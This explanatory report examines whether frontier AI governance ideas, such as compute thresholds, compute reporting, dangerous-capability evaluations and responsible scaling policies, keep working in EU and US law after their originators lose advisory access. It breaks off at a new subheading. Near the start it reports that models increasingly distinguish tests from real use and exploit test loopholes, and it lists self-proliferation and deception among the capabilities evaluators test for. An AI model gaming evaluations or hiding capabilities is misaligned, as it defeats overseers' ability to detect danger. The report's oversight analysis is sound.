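# Do AI safety ideas keep working in law and company practice after their authors lose access?

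## What it means for a safety idea to outlast its authors' access

Frontier AI governance is the set of laws, government tests and company policies for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Much of it comes from proposals made between 2022 and 2024 by a fairly small group of researchers at AI companies, universities and policy institutes. They proposed thresholds of computing power above which legal duties would begin, a duty to tell governments about large training runs, tests for dangerous capabilities, and company policies that require stronger safeguards for stronger models. Governments and companies adopted versions of all four, often while the researchers were advising them. Some of the researchers have since lost that advisory role, most visibly in Washington, and their ideas now depend on officials, lawyers and managers who mostly had no part in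 developing them.

An idea can remain in use after its authors lose access but no longer work as intended. In February 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister of electronics and information technology, wrote a foreword to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report, which grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, surveys the evidence on AI safety. Vaishnaw singled out model evaluations, dangerous-capability thresholds and "if-then" safety commitments as practical ways to make severe failures rarer. A few years earlier, these terms appeared mainly in a small research literature. But in the same report, Bengio and colleagues warn that testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed.

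The same document is poor evidence about what happens once the originators, the people who first proposed these ideas, lose access. Yoshua Bengio, its chair, co-wrote two of the founding papers. Girish Sastry, lead author of one of those papers, was in the writing group, and several other originators reviewed the document informally. They still had access, meaning they could influence a decision directly by holding a post, advising officials or commenting on drafts. An idea's survival shows that it can last without its originators' influence only if their access has ended or at least shrunk.

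### The four ideas

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a thousand of them would need about a year to reach 10²⁵, the figure in the EU's AI Act, and ten thousand would need the same time to reach 10²⁶, the figure in President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The worry was that a model able to, for example, help a non-expert build a biological weapon would reach the public before anyone had examined it closely. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested very large training compute as an initial way to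 identify such models. The suggestion relies on scaling laws, the observed pattern that more compute lowers a model's prediction error. Lower error tends to bring more capability, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues goals its makers did not intend. A developer can estimate a model's compute before training starts, when nobody can yet measure its danger, and a cloud company can check the figure. Heim and Koessler therefore treat the threshold as a filter that brings a model to a regulator's attention and triggers closer testing. The test results should then determine which safeguards the model needs.

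Compute reporting is a duty to tell a government about large training runs or computing clusters. It was meant to address the risk that a regulator might learn of a dangerous system only after its release or an accident. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power, and that outside China a few cloud companies own most of the data centres that can do it. If those companies must check who their customers are and report very large jobs, and developers must report their own runs, a government can know who is training what. It can then ask for audits before release, and after an incident it can find the model's operator and have the cloud company shut the system down. Sastry and colleagues add that a regulator can be confident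 that no one is building an excessively risky system only if the reports are accurate and secure, and are accompanied by something like external auditing. They also warn that a government file on every frontier project would be a prime target for spies, so a badly run scheme could spread the knowledge it was meant to monitor.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do serious harm. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) defined "extreme" as roughly tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They listed nine capabilities to test for, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation, which is a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running outside its developer's control. They paired these tests with alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined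 to use its capabilities harmfully. The results feed into a risk assessment that informs or binds decisions about whether to continue training, whether and how to release the model, and how well to guard it against theft. A bad enough result should delay or pause a training run. The nine capabilities also include situational awareness, which covers a model's ability to tell whether it is being trained, evaluated or deployed. Bengio and colleagues now describe this ability as a problem for the tests themselves.

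A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a company's own commitment to keep its safeguards ahead of its models. The research group METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the idea in September 2023, a week after Anthropic published its policy, which still has that name. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five components: limits (which test results would mean that scaling up further is unsafe), protections, evaluation procedures, a response that includes readiness to pause, and accountability. The central device is the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches a stated capability, the company will have stated safeguards in place or stop work. METR's example is a model that could talk a would-be terrorist through biology protocols. Its developer would need to prevent users from getting that help, or refrain from deploying the model even internally. It would also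 need security good enough to keep thieves from taking the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), or else avoid developing further models of that kind. METR allowed an exception for a company that judged its rivals' progress too dangerous to leave unanswered, which could continue if it openly told its staff, its board and the state that its scaling was no longer safe. Documents of this kind are now generally called frontier safety frameworks.

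These ideas depend on each other. The threshold determines which models need reporting and testing, the tests show when a company must act on an if-then commitment, and someone else must be able to act if the company does not. Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and discussed penalties and licences. METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and in October 2023 it edited its page after readers worried that people would treat RSPs as a substitute for regulation. So a legislature that accurately copies one idea, such as the threshold, may be adopting something that was never meant to work alone.

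### The originators and their access

The group was small, and its papers shared authors. Seven people co-wrote both the Shevlane and Anderljung papers, and two of them, Markus Anderljung and Shahar Avin, also co-wrote the Sastry paper. METR credits much of the intellectual content of RSPs to Paul Christiano, another of Shevlane's co-authors. Their employers in 2023 included Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford and the Alignment Research Center, METR's parent organisation at the time. Many of them therefore worked for the companies that would have to adopt the ideas. Members of the group also disagreed. Sara Hooker, who co-wrote the Anderljung paper, argued a year later that compute was a doubtful proxy for risk, and Heim and Koessler wrote partly in reply to her.

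Access to governments came quickly. By September 2023 METR was consulting with several parties on responsible scaling policies, and a California state senator and Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, were discussing the idea in public. In its *Responsible Capability Scaling* statement, Anthropic welcomed the British government's advocacy of the approach. In 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the new US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, who had signed both 2023 papers, was chief technology officer of its British counterpart. Bengio and Anderljung were among the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

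Access to government narrowed in Washington in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office. That June, the government removed the word "safety" from the name of the US testing centre. Brussels and London stayed more open, and the British institute still helps to run the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*. Individual researchers' access to companies also changed. Sastry was at OpenAI when his paper came out in February 2024, and the 2026 report lists him as independent. Access is therefore a matter of degree, and a partial loss is weaker evidence than a total loss about whether ideas can outlast it.

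### How an idea can persist without its authors

Codification means writing an idea into a law, regulation, standard or binding company policy, so that its force does not depend on anyone's goodwill. A statutory duty binds even officials and companies that have never heard of the paper it came from. How much ongoing attention a codified idea needs depends on the drafting. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, contrasts American public pensions, whose formulas are so detailed that the programmes run almost automatically, with tax breaks for workplace benefits, which let employers decide whether to offer benefits and who gets them.

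Repeal is also difficult. Hacker draws here on the political scientist George Tsebelis, who argued that policies become more stable as more bodies must agree to change them and as those bodies' views move further apart. In the United States, repealing a statute normally requires both chambers of Congress and the president, while a president can revoke an executive order alone. Whether an idea is codified in a statute or an executive order therefore matters as much as whether it is codified at all.

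A rule is also more likely to last when people's work depends on it. Hacker argues that policies last when they give rise to large organisations with high start-up costs and when organised groups plan around them. American pensioners fight cuts to Social Security effectively, but recipients of cash assistance for the poor were too weak and fragmented to unite against the welfare reform of 1996. For AI, the equivalent group would be government testers, compliance teams and outside auditors. METR was counting on something like this when it hoped that later regulators could hire the people who had put RSPs into practice. The safeguard is imperfect, because such people are only sure to defend the continuation of their work, which may no longer reduce any risk.

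Other jurisdictions can copy a rule, and the copy may outlast the original. Heim and Koessler found training compute among the criteria for "critical AI" in an early draft of a Chinese AI law. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, and report that a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of these practices by law. But a rule's text is easier to copy than the reasons for it, and whoever copies a number may leave out the argument about when to change it.

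Finally, the originators' colleagues may move into the bodies that carry out the idea. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), show how much this can matter with a case from Robert Lieberman's work. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Congress made weak more or less on purpose. Its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, the courts read the law broadly, and a weak provision became one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. This is probably the most effective of the mechanisms and also the hardest to interpret. If an originator's former co-author runs the office, the originators still have access through that person.

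### How an idea can empty while its form survives

Scholars of welfare states and labour markets have faced a similar puzzle for decades, because the laws they study often stayed the same while the effects changed a great deal. In the *Introduction* to their 2005 collection *Beyond Continuity*, Streeck and Thelen complained that researchers tended to understate such change or dismiss it as minor adjustment. Later studies name several ways it happens.

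Drift happens when a rule loses its effect because the world changes while its text does not. Hacker's main example is a clause in a 1974 American law on workplace benefits, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act. The clause exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly. Almost nobody noticed it, since most plans then ran through independent insurers, which the states did regulate. Employers then rushed to set up exempt plans, and state regulation covered less and less of the market. To keep things that way, employers only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which proved fairly easy. Hacker stresses that drift can look like something nobody controls, but often somebody is blocking changes to the rule.

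Galvin and Hacker (2020) mention a simpler case, the minimum wage, in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*. A wage floor set in dollars buys less each year unless lawmakers raise it or index it to prices. The effect of a fixed compute threshold also changes over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Refinements added after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, while usually requiring about one per cent of that compute. But while a minimum wage has to go up with prices to keep its value, it is less clear which way a compute threshold should move. Heim and Koessler give reasons to lower it over time (more efficient algorithms) and reasons to raise it (evidence that the models it covers are harmless, or a growing number of small developers above it). No equivalent of a price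 index exists to adjust it automatically.

Conversion means that people keep an institution or rule but use it for a different purpose. Mahoney and Thelen cite the YMCA, which began with a mainly religious mission. It kept its name and buildings but gradually became a broad community organisation as society grew more secular and new leaders took over. A government testing office could be converted in the same way, because its staff, laboratories and agreements with companies could serve many purposes besides detecting catastrophic risk.

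Theorists do not quite agree on when to expect drift and when to expect conversion. In Hacker's scheme, when formal repeal is hard, rules that leave little discretion to the people who apply them undergo drift, and rules that leave a lot undergo conversion. We would then expect drift for a fixed compute threshold and conversion for a testing office with a broad mandate. Mahoney and Thelen think that actors strong enough to block repeal can often block reinterpretation too, so they expect conversion mainly where such actors are weak. For a precise rule with strong defenders, they expect layering, in which opponents leave the old rule alone and add new ones beside it. Hacker's version seems to fit AI rules better, if only because reinterpreting an office's mandate can take no more than an instruction from above, but eight cases over three years are not enough evidence to choose between the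 two accounts.

A safety idea can fail even if its purpose and the outside world stay the same. In a 1977 article on formal structure as "myth and ceremony", the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt structures that the society around them regards as proper, then keep those structures from affecting their daily work. They called this decoupling. In their example, hospitals focus on treating patients and avoid looking closely at how many they cure. An AI company could likewise run every evaluation on its list and make its release decisions without looking at the results.

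Lauren Edelman described the legal version in 1992. American civil rights law prohibited discrimination at work without spelling out what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded by setting up equal opportunity offices and writing anti-discrimination rules, which showed attention to the law whether or not hiring and promotion changed. This is symbolic compliance, which means producing the documents or offices a rule asks for without changing the conduct it was meant to change. Frontier safety frameworks look vulnerable to it because a document is the easiest thing for a regulator to demand, and the company writing it knows far more about the model than the regulator does. But Edelman also saw that an office set up for show can acquire staff who believe in its purpose and press for it from inside. A rule that companies follow only on paper may therefore regain its effect, much as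 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's did.

### Four tests

Judging what has become of an idea in a given place requires a record of who still had access there and answers to four questions.

A reader can usually check in a minute, using statute books or official journals, whether a law is still in force. Company policies take more care, because a company can rewrite its own policy and may remove the promise to pause while keeping the document's title. METR had this in mind when it asked that changes to a responsible scaling policy (RSP) not be rushed or opaque.

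One way to test whether a safety idea changes conduct is to look for decisions that would otherwise have gone another way, such as a late release, an extra safeguard, or a report that a company would have preferred not to file. Bengio and colleagues describe a possible example. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Shevlane and colleagues had set out that sequence two years earlier. But the companies might have done the same without a written framework, out of fear of lawsuits or bad publicity, and this sort of doubt rarely goes away completely. The same test can reveal decoupling and symbolic compliance, in which companies produce extensive paperwork but don't change their conduct.

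One test is whether the idea still addresses the original risk. A rule can be in force and change behaviour without doing so. Companies might report every training run above a threshold after dangerous models have started to come from below it, or a testing office might do excellent work on some other problem. An idea should be judged against the steps to harm described in the founding papers. This is a better standard than resemblance to the original proposal, because the originators expected revision. Anderljung and colleagues said that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for regulatory use. If officials raise a threshold for good reasons, the idea has not decayed.

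One test of whether a safety idea lasts is whether someone who understands its purpose can revise it. Galvin and Hacker observe that lawmakers try hard to include automatic updates, such as inflation indexing, because passing new rules is so difficult. AI risk has no comparable index. Capability tests and risk estimates track danger better than compute does, but they are much harder to carry out, and Heim and Koessler judge them unsuitable for now as a first filter. Revision therefore requires a person or body, not necessarily an originator of the idea, with the legal power to change the rule and enough understanding of its purpose to know in which direction to change it. If no such person or body remains, a rule may pass the other three tests this year and fail them after the next few generations of models, without anyone having decided that it should.

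## Training-compute thresholds in European and American law

A compute threshold is the easiest of the four ideas to write into a statute because it is mostly a single number. The European Union set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Biden administration used 10²⁶ in an executive order. California and New York later adopted the Biden figure, even though President Trump had already revoked the order.

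### Why legislators chose compute

A regulator who wants to examine dangerous models before release first has to identify them among many others. A model's capabilities are awkward to use as a legal criterion, though they seem the natural choice, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) explains why. A developer learns what a model can do only after paying to train it. No standard set of tests exists, so two evaluators can reach different verdicts on the same model. A company could train its model to score just under a legal limit. It is also much harder to show that a model lacks a capability than that it has one.

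Compute avoids most of these problems, because developers can estimate it in advance and outsiders can check it afterwards. In a study for the European Commission, *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) estimate that a developer knows one to three weeks before the main training run whether the model will pass a given threshold. Outsiders can do the later check using the chip-hours that a cloud company billed, without seeing how the model works.

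Compute is also a rough guide to capability, because of the scaling laws. It predicts average performance over many tasks better than performance on any single task, and some abilities appear suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely add or subtract, but performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. This unpredictability is part of the case for a threshold, since a new and untested ability is most likely to appear first in the largest models.

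A high threshold also spares small developers, such as university laboratories and ordinary start-ups, which never come near it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop, and outside estimates for Google's Gemini Ultra range from $70 million to $290 million.

Pistillo and colleagues, including Lennart Heim, also treat the compute threshold as a first filter, since compute does not measure danger. They acknowledge that the threshold misses some dangerous models. When researchers changed the goal of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, to finding toxic molecules, it proposed tens of thousands in less than six hours. Specialised models like this can need so little compute that no practical threshold would catch them.

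### Calculating a model's training compute

For a language model, the usual estimate is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from counting operations. To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

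A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is well above the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is a real model of about this size, and Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵. To reach 10²⁶ with 15 trillion tokens, a developer would need about 1.1 trillion parameters. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, send each token through only part of the network, so N should count only the parameters that a token uses. A very large model of this kind can therefore still fall below a threshold.

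Someone who does not know N and D can estimate training compute from the hardware. According to leaked data cited in the news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At full speed, that many chips would perform about 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 95 days. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which implies that the chips averaged about a third of full speed. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both calculations from developers, since a large gap between them would suggest an error or an omission.

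The formula covers only the main training run, but the AI Act counts all compute used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A model can therefore exceed the European legal threshold even if the usual estimate is below it. There is still no agreed standard for counting the compute outside the main run.

### From research proposals to statutes

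OpenAI and Microsoft were both proposing training-compute thresholds by May 2023, two months before Anderljung and colleagues listed one among several ways to define a frontier model. Supporters disagreed about how high to set the threshold. Some wanted it at the level of the models then on the market, around 10²⁵ FLOP. Others wanted 10²⁶ or even 10²⁷, so that the law would apply only to models that nobody had built yet.

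President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required developers to report to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly five times the compute of GPT-4. This threshold was interim, and the order required the Secretary of Commerce to update it regularly. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, which partly addressed the MegaSyn problem.

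The EU settled on the lower figure a few weeks later. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, regulated AI systems according to their use. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, describes how lawmakers added a parallel set of rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared midway through the legislative process. In October 2023 some negotiators suggested extra duties for "very capable" models above a compute threshold. In November France, Germany and Italy, along with the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha, objected to regulating general-purpose models in this way and nearly caused the talks to fail. The December 2023 agreement kept the rules and presumed that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP had "high-impact capabilities" and so posed a systemic risk. At the time, this covered GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and very few other models.

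Neither government explained its compute threshold, as the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point out in *Beyond FLOPs* (2026). Erben and colleagues, working for the European Commission, could only infer that the EU's legislators probably wanted to cover the most advanced models at the time. Anyone judging whether the figure is out of date therefore has to guess what it was for.

The American threshold of 10²⁶, an interim figure from an executive order that has since been revoked, is now part of two state statutes. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a safety bill that used the threshold. The legislature passed it after adding a condition that the compute must cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous or more so. Exactly a year later he signed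 SB 53, a milder law with the same threshold. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and called the figure "an acceptable starting point". New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025, and legislators in Arizona have proposed a bill with New York's criteria.

One federal compute threshold also stayed in force after the change of president. A Treasury rule in effect since January 2025 restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies, partly according to how much compute their systems take to train. The rule has a different purpose from safety regulation, and crossing its threshold does not trigger a safety test.

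### What the thresholds trigger

The American entries in this table follow Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Extra conditions | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None, but a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk | Notice to the Commission, model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | 10²⁶; 10²³ for mainly biological data | None | Reports to the federal government |
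| US Treasury investment rule | 10²⁵; 10²⁴ for mainly biological data; 10²³ for notice only | The investment is in a Chinese AI company | A ban on certain investments, or notice to the Treasury |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Transparency duties and, for large developers, a published safety framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Compute cost above $100 million; models distilled from such models also count | Safety and reporting duties |

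The EU threshold is only a presumption, so the law can correct it when it misclassifies a model in either direction. A developer can contest the classification of a model above the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. In its published answers to questions about the Act, the Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can determine its classification.

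The American conditions narrow the laws' coverage, except for New York's clause on distillation, which widens it. A revenue or cost test protects smaller companies as compute gets cheaper and 10²⁶ FLOP comes within their reach. A developer must meet the test as well as pass the compute threshold, so adding a test can only shrink the set of models or companies that the law covers. New York's cost condition may shrink it steadily. Once a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs less than $100 million, the cost condition will set the effective threshold, and the amount of compute that $100 million buys goes up every year.

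### How a fixed number drifts

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. A capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would then take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. By the third year, a developer could build a model with that capability and stay below even the European threshold.

It is uncertain how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Pistillo and colleagues cite research in which algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a capability that now requires 10²⁶ FLOP, the American line, would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ after three years, which is below the European line. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, uses a doubling time of 16 months, which gives about 2.1 × 10²⁵.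 A capability would fall from the American line to the European one in about two years on the fastest of these assumptions and in more than four on the slowest, both within the likely lifetime of a statute.

Several techniques further weaken the link between compute and capability. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the new model can acquire much of the stronger model's capability with a fraction of the compute. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and the training process rewards good answers, has also become a larger part of development. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used roughly 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on work after the main run. They add that a year earlier they would probably not have foreseen such a shift. The EU's cumulative count should include reinforcement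 learning, since it happens before release, but a regulator who relies on 6ND will miss it.

Training thresholds do not count inference-time compute, the work a model does while answering. A developer can train a smaller model, let it reason longer on each question and get an equally capable system. Something like this happened at OpenAI in 2025. If GPT-5 had continued the trend of earlier GPT models, its main training run would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP. Instead it used less than its predecessor GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI had put at roughly 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI estimates that Transformer reports. If both estimates are right, the main training run of OpenAI's flagship model fell below the American threshold.

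Transformer also gives reasons to think this was a pause. OpenAI lacked the spare chips for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and for a while reinforcement learning was a cheaper way to improve a model. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, did not expect a run of that size before 2027.

Growth in training compute causes the opposite kind of drift. The compute used to train notable models rose four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a fixed threshold falls steadily further behind the frontier and covers more ordinary models. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. Only two, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP. These counts are uncertain because many developers publish nothing about their training runs, and when Epoch AI infers compute from a model's test scores, it is off by a factor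 of 2.2 on average.

The best available figures for the end of 2026 are projections. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch AI made this forecast in May 2025, before GPT-5 broke the trend, so the lower half of the range seems more likely for now. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues think a threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The European threshold already covered more models than that when the duties for such models took effect in August 2025.

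### Who can change the numbers

The AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold by delegated act, without the EU having to reopen the Act itself. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027 and make recommendations every year, but only the legislature can act on them. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a new state office update the threshold on its own authority. The Secretary of Commerce lost the power to revise the federal threshold when the executive order was revoked.

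None of these powers had led to a new threshold by April 2026. In the EU, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold in the summer of 2025 to lighten the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for companies to rebut the presumption. In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, the Commission had still not committed to an update, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. When the EU postponed other parts of the Act in 2026, it kept the original timetable for the provisions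 on general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review.

The originators of compute thresholds had plenty of access throughout. Heim co-wrote the study by Erben and colleagues, which the Commission's own research centre published. It recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year. The European delay is therefore poor evidence that thresholds become outdated because their inventors have been shut out, since a rule can become outdated even while the people who understand it best are advising the body that can fix it.

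One possible reason for the delay is the old uncertainty about whether to raise or lower the threshold. Erben and colleagues attribute this to the threshold's unstated purpose. It should rise with the frontier if it is meant to show what is coming, but fall if it is meant to cover every model with a given dangerous capability. They recommended raising the European threshold to 10²⁶, which would have had odd results at first. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 estimates, it would have covered Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 but not GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI had no figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It would also have excluded both Mistral models on the list, at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10²⁵, which may help to explain the French position. The case for 10²⁶ is probably stronger now than when the study came out, because dozens of models are approaching or passing that level.

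### Are compute thresholds obsolete?

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn think more efficient models will very likely make the existing thresholds obsolete. In their view, a compute threshold will always cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. A company might also stop training just below the threshold to avoid regulation, and release a model that is more error-prone than it needed to be. CERRE objects to the principle of a compute threshold, because relying on a single measure departs from the EU's aim of writing rules that do not favour one technology over another.

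These criticisms are largely correct about individual models, but they matter less if the purpose is to identify developers. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from only 12 companies, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. A regulator who misjudged half the models would still have known which companies to contact. Efficiency gains do not take the leading companies below the threshold either, as long as they use the saved compute to train larger models, which Erben and colleagues say has been the usual pattern. A company at the frontier would have to give up a good deal of capability to stay below 10²⁵.

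The reply is weaker for companies just behind the frontier. The list includes no DeepSeek model, although R1 was one of the reasoning models that made observers doubt the importance of scale. The reply is weaker still for the original worry about a model that helps a novice build a biological weapon. The first such model will probably come from a company that the threshold covers, but three years later a much smaller developer may be able to build one using less compute than the threshold. The threshold will then be useful only if regulators and companies have used those three years to prepare defences.

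One fix, suggested by Erben and colleagues, is to set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. The largest that Epoch AI listed in July 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, so the threshold would have been about 5 × 10²⁵. This would keep the number of covered models manageable. In the middle scenario of Epoch AI's projections, about 11 notable models in 2030 are within a factor of ten of the largest run, while 235 exceed 10²⁶. But a moving threshold would stop covering older capabilities as they became cheaper to reproduce, and a company could not know whether its model was covered without knowing what its rivals had trained.

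Another fix is to measure "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms roughly as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law could then set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP at 2023 efficiency. This would give compute thresholds the index they lack, but Pistillo and colleagues report that nobody has agreed on how to calculate it. It also would not account for improved defences.

Other proposals regulate companies instead of models. A Michigan bill, HB 4668, would cover any developer that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation. A company's total spending includes large training runs, reinforcement learning and inference, and an accountant can check it. However, spending thresholds also become outdated. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10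 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), so $100 million is already a very low bar for a frontier company. The threshold could in time cover many firms that do nothing dangerous, and a small team that distils someone else's model could stay under it.

Capability tests come closest to measuring the risk itself, and the EU has done some of the groundwork for using them. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) published companion studies on classifying models by their capabilities, their scores on safety benchmarks and the number of people they reach. The Commission could use such criteria to designate a dangerous model below 10²⁵ FLOP without changing the threshold. But LexisNexis reports that in February 2026 the Commission put the criteria for systemic risk on a list of lower priorities. Designation also requires people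 who can examine models one at a time. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers to enforce these rules took effect on 2 August 2026. That is about one person for each model Epoch AI had found above the threshold a year earlier.

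## Compute reporting to the US government, 2023 to 2025

US policy first used 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold for requiring companies to report to the government. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting information from companies that were training very large models or planned to. The reporting ended less than fifteen months after the order was issued, when President Trump revoked it.

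### What section 4.2 required

The order (Federal Register, 2023) covered companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which are broadly trained models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological. A developer had to describe its current and planned training, say who owned and held the model's weights, and explain how it protected the training and the weights from intruders. It also had to report the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order named biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication, which overlapped a good deal with the list that Shevlane and colleagues had published five months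 earlier.

Until the government issued its own guidance on red-teaming, a developer had to report only the tests it had chosen to run, so a company that had not tested for self-replication had no results on it to report.

Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report it, including its location and total computing power. The rule applied to clusters housed in one data centre, with fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations a second.

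The order based both duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prepare American industry to supply the national defence. The Act also lets the government demand reports, inspect a company's books and take sworn testimony. A separate part of section 4.2 used emergency economic powers to have American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. Sastry and colleagues had wanted cloud companies to report very large jobs whether or not the customer was foreign. Under the order, if an American developer rented chips from a cloud company, the cloud company would report that the cluster existed, but only the developer would report what it was training there.

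### How much warning a cluster report gave

Suppose a company builds a cluster with a theoretical maximum of exactly 10²⁰ operations a second. By the figures in Heim and Koessler, that is about 320,000 A100 chips, some thirteen times as many as OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume the cluster averages 40 per cent of its maximum:

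0.4 × 10²⁰ = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days

The cluster would therefore take about a month to train a model that crossed the other threshold, and could do about a dozen such runs a year. Its owner had to report the cluster before any model trained on it crossed that threshold. A regulator who knew of the cluster could ask what it was for, and could notice if nobody reported a large run from it.

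The warning was not guaranteed, because a cluster a fifth of that size fell well below the reporting line but could still reach 10²⁶ operations in about 145 days. The cluster rule was nearly useless for biological models, since the full-size cluster would pass 10²³ operations in 42 minutes and one a thousandth of its size would need only a month. In those cases the government depended on developers to report their own plans.

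### The survey and the proposed quarterly rule

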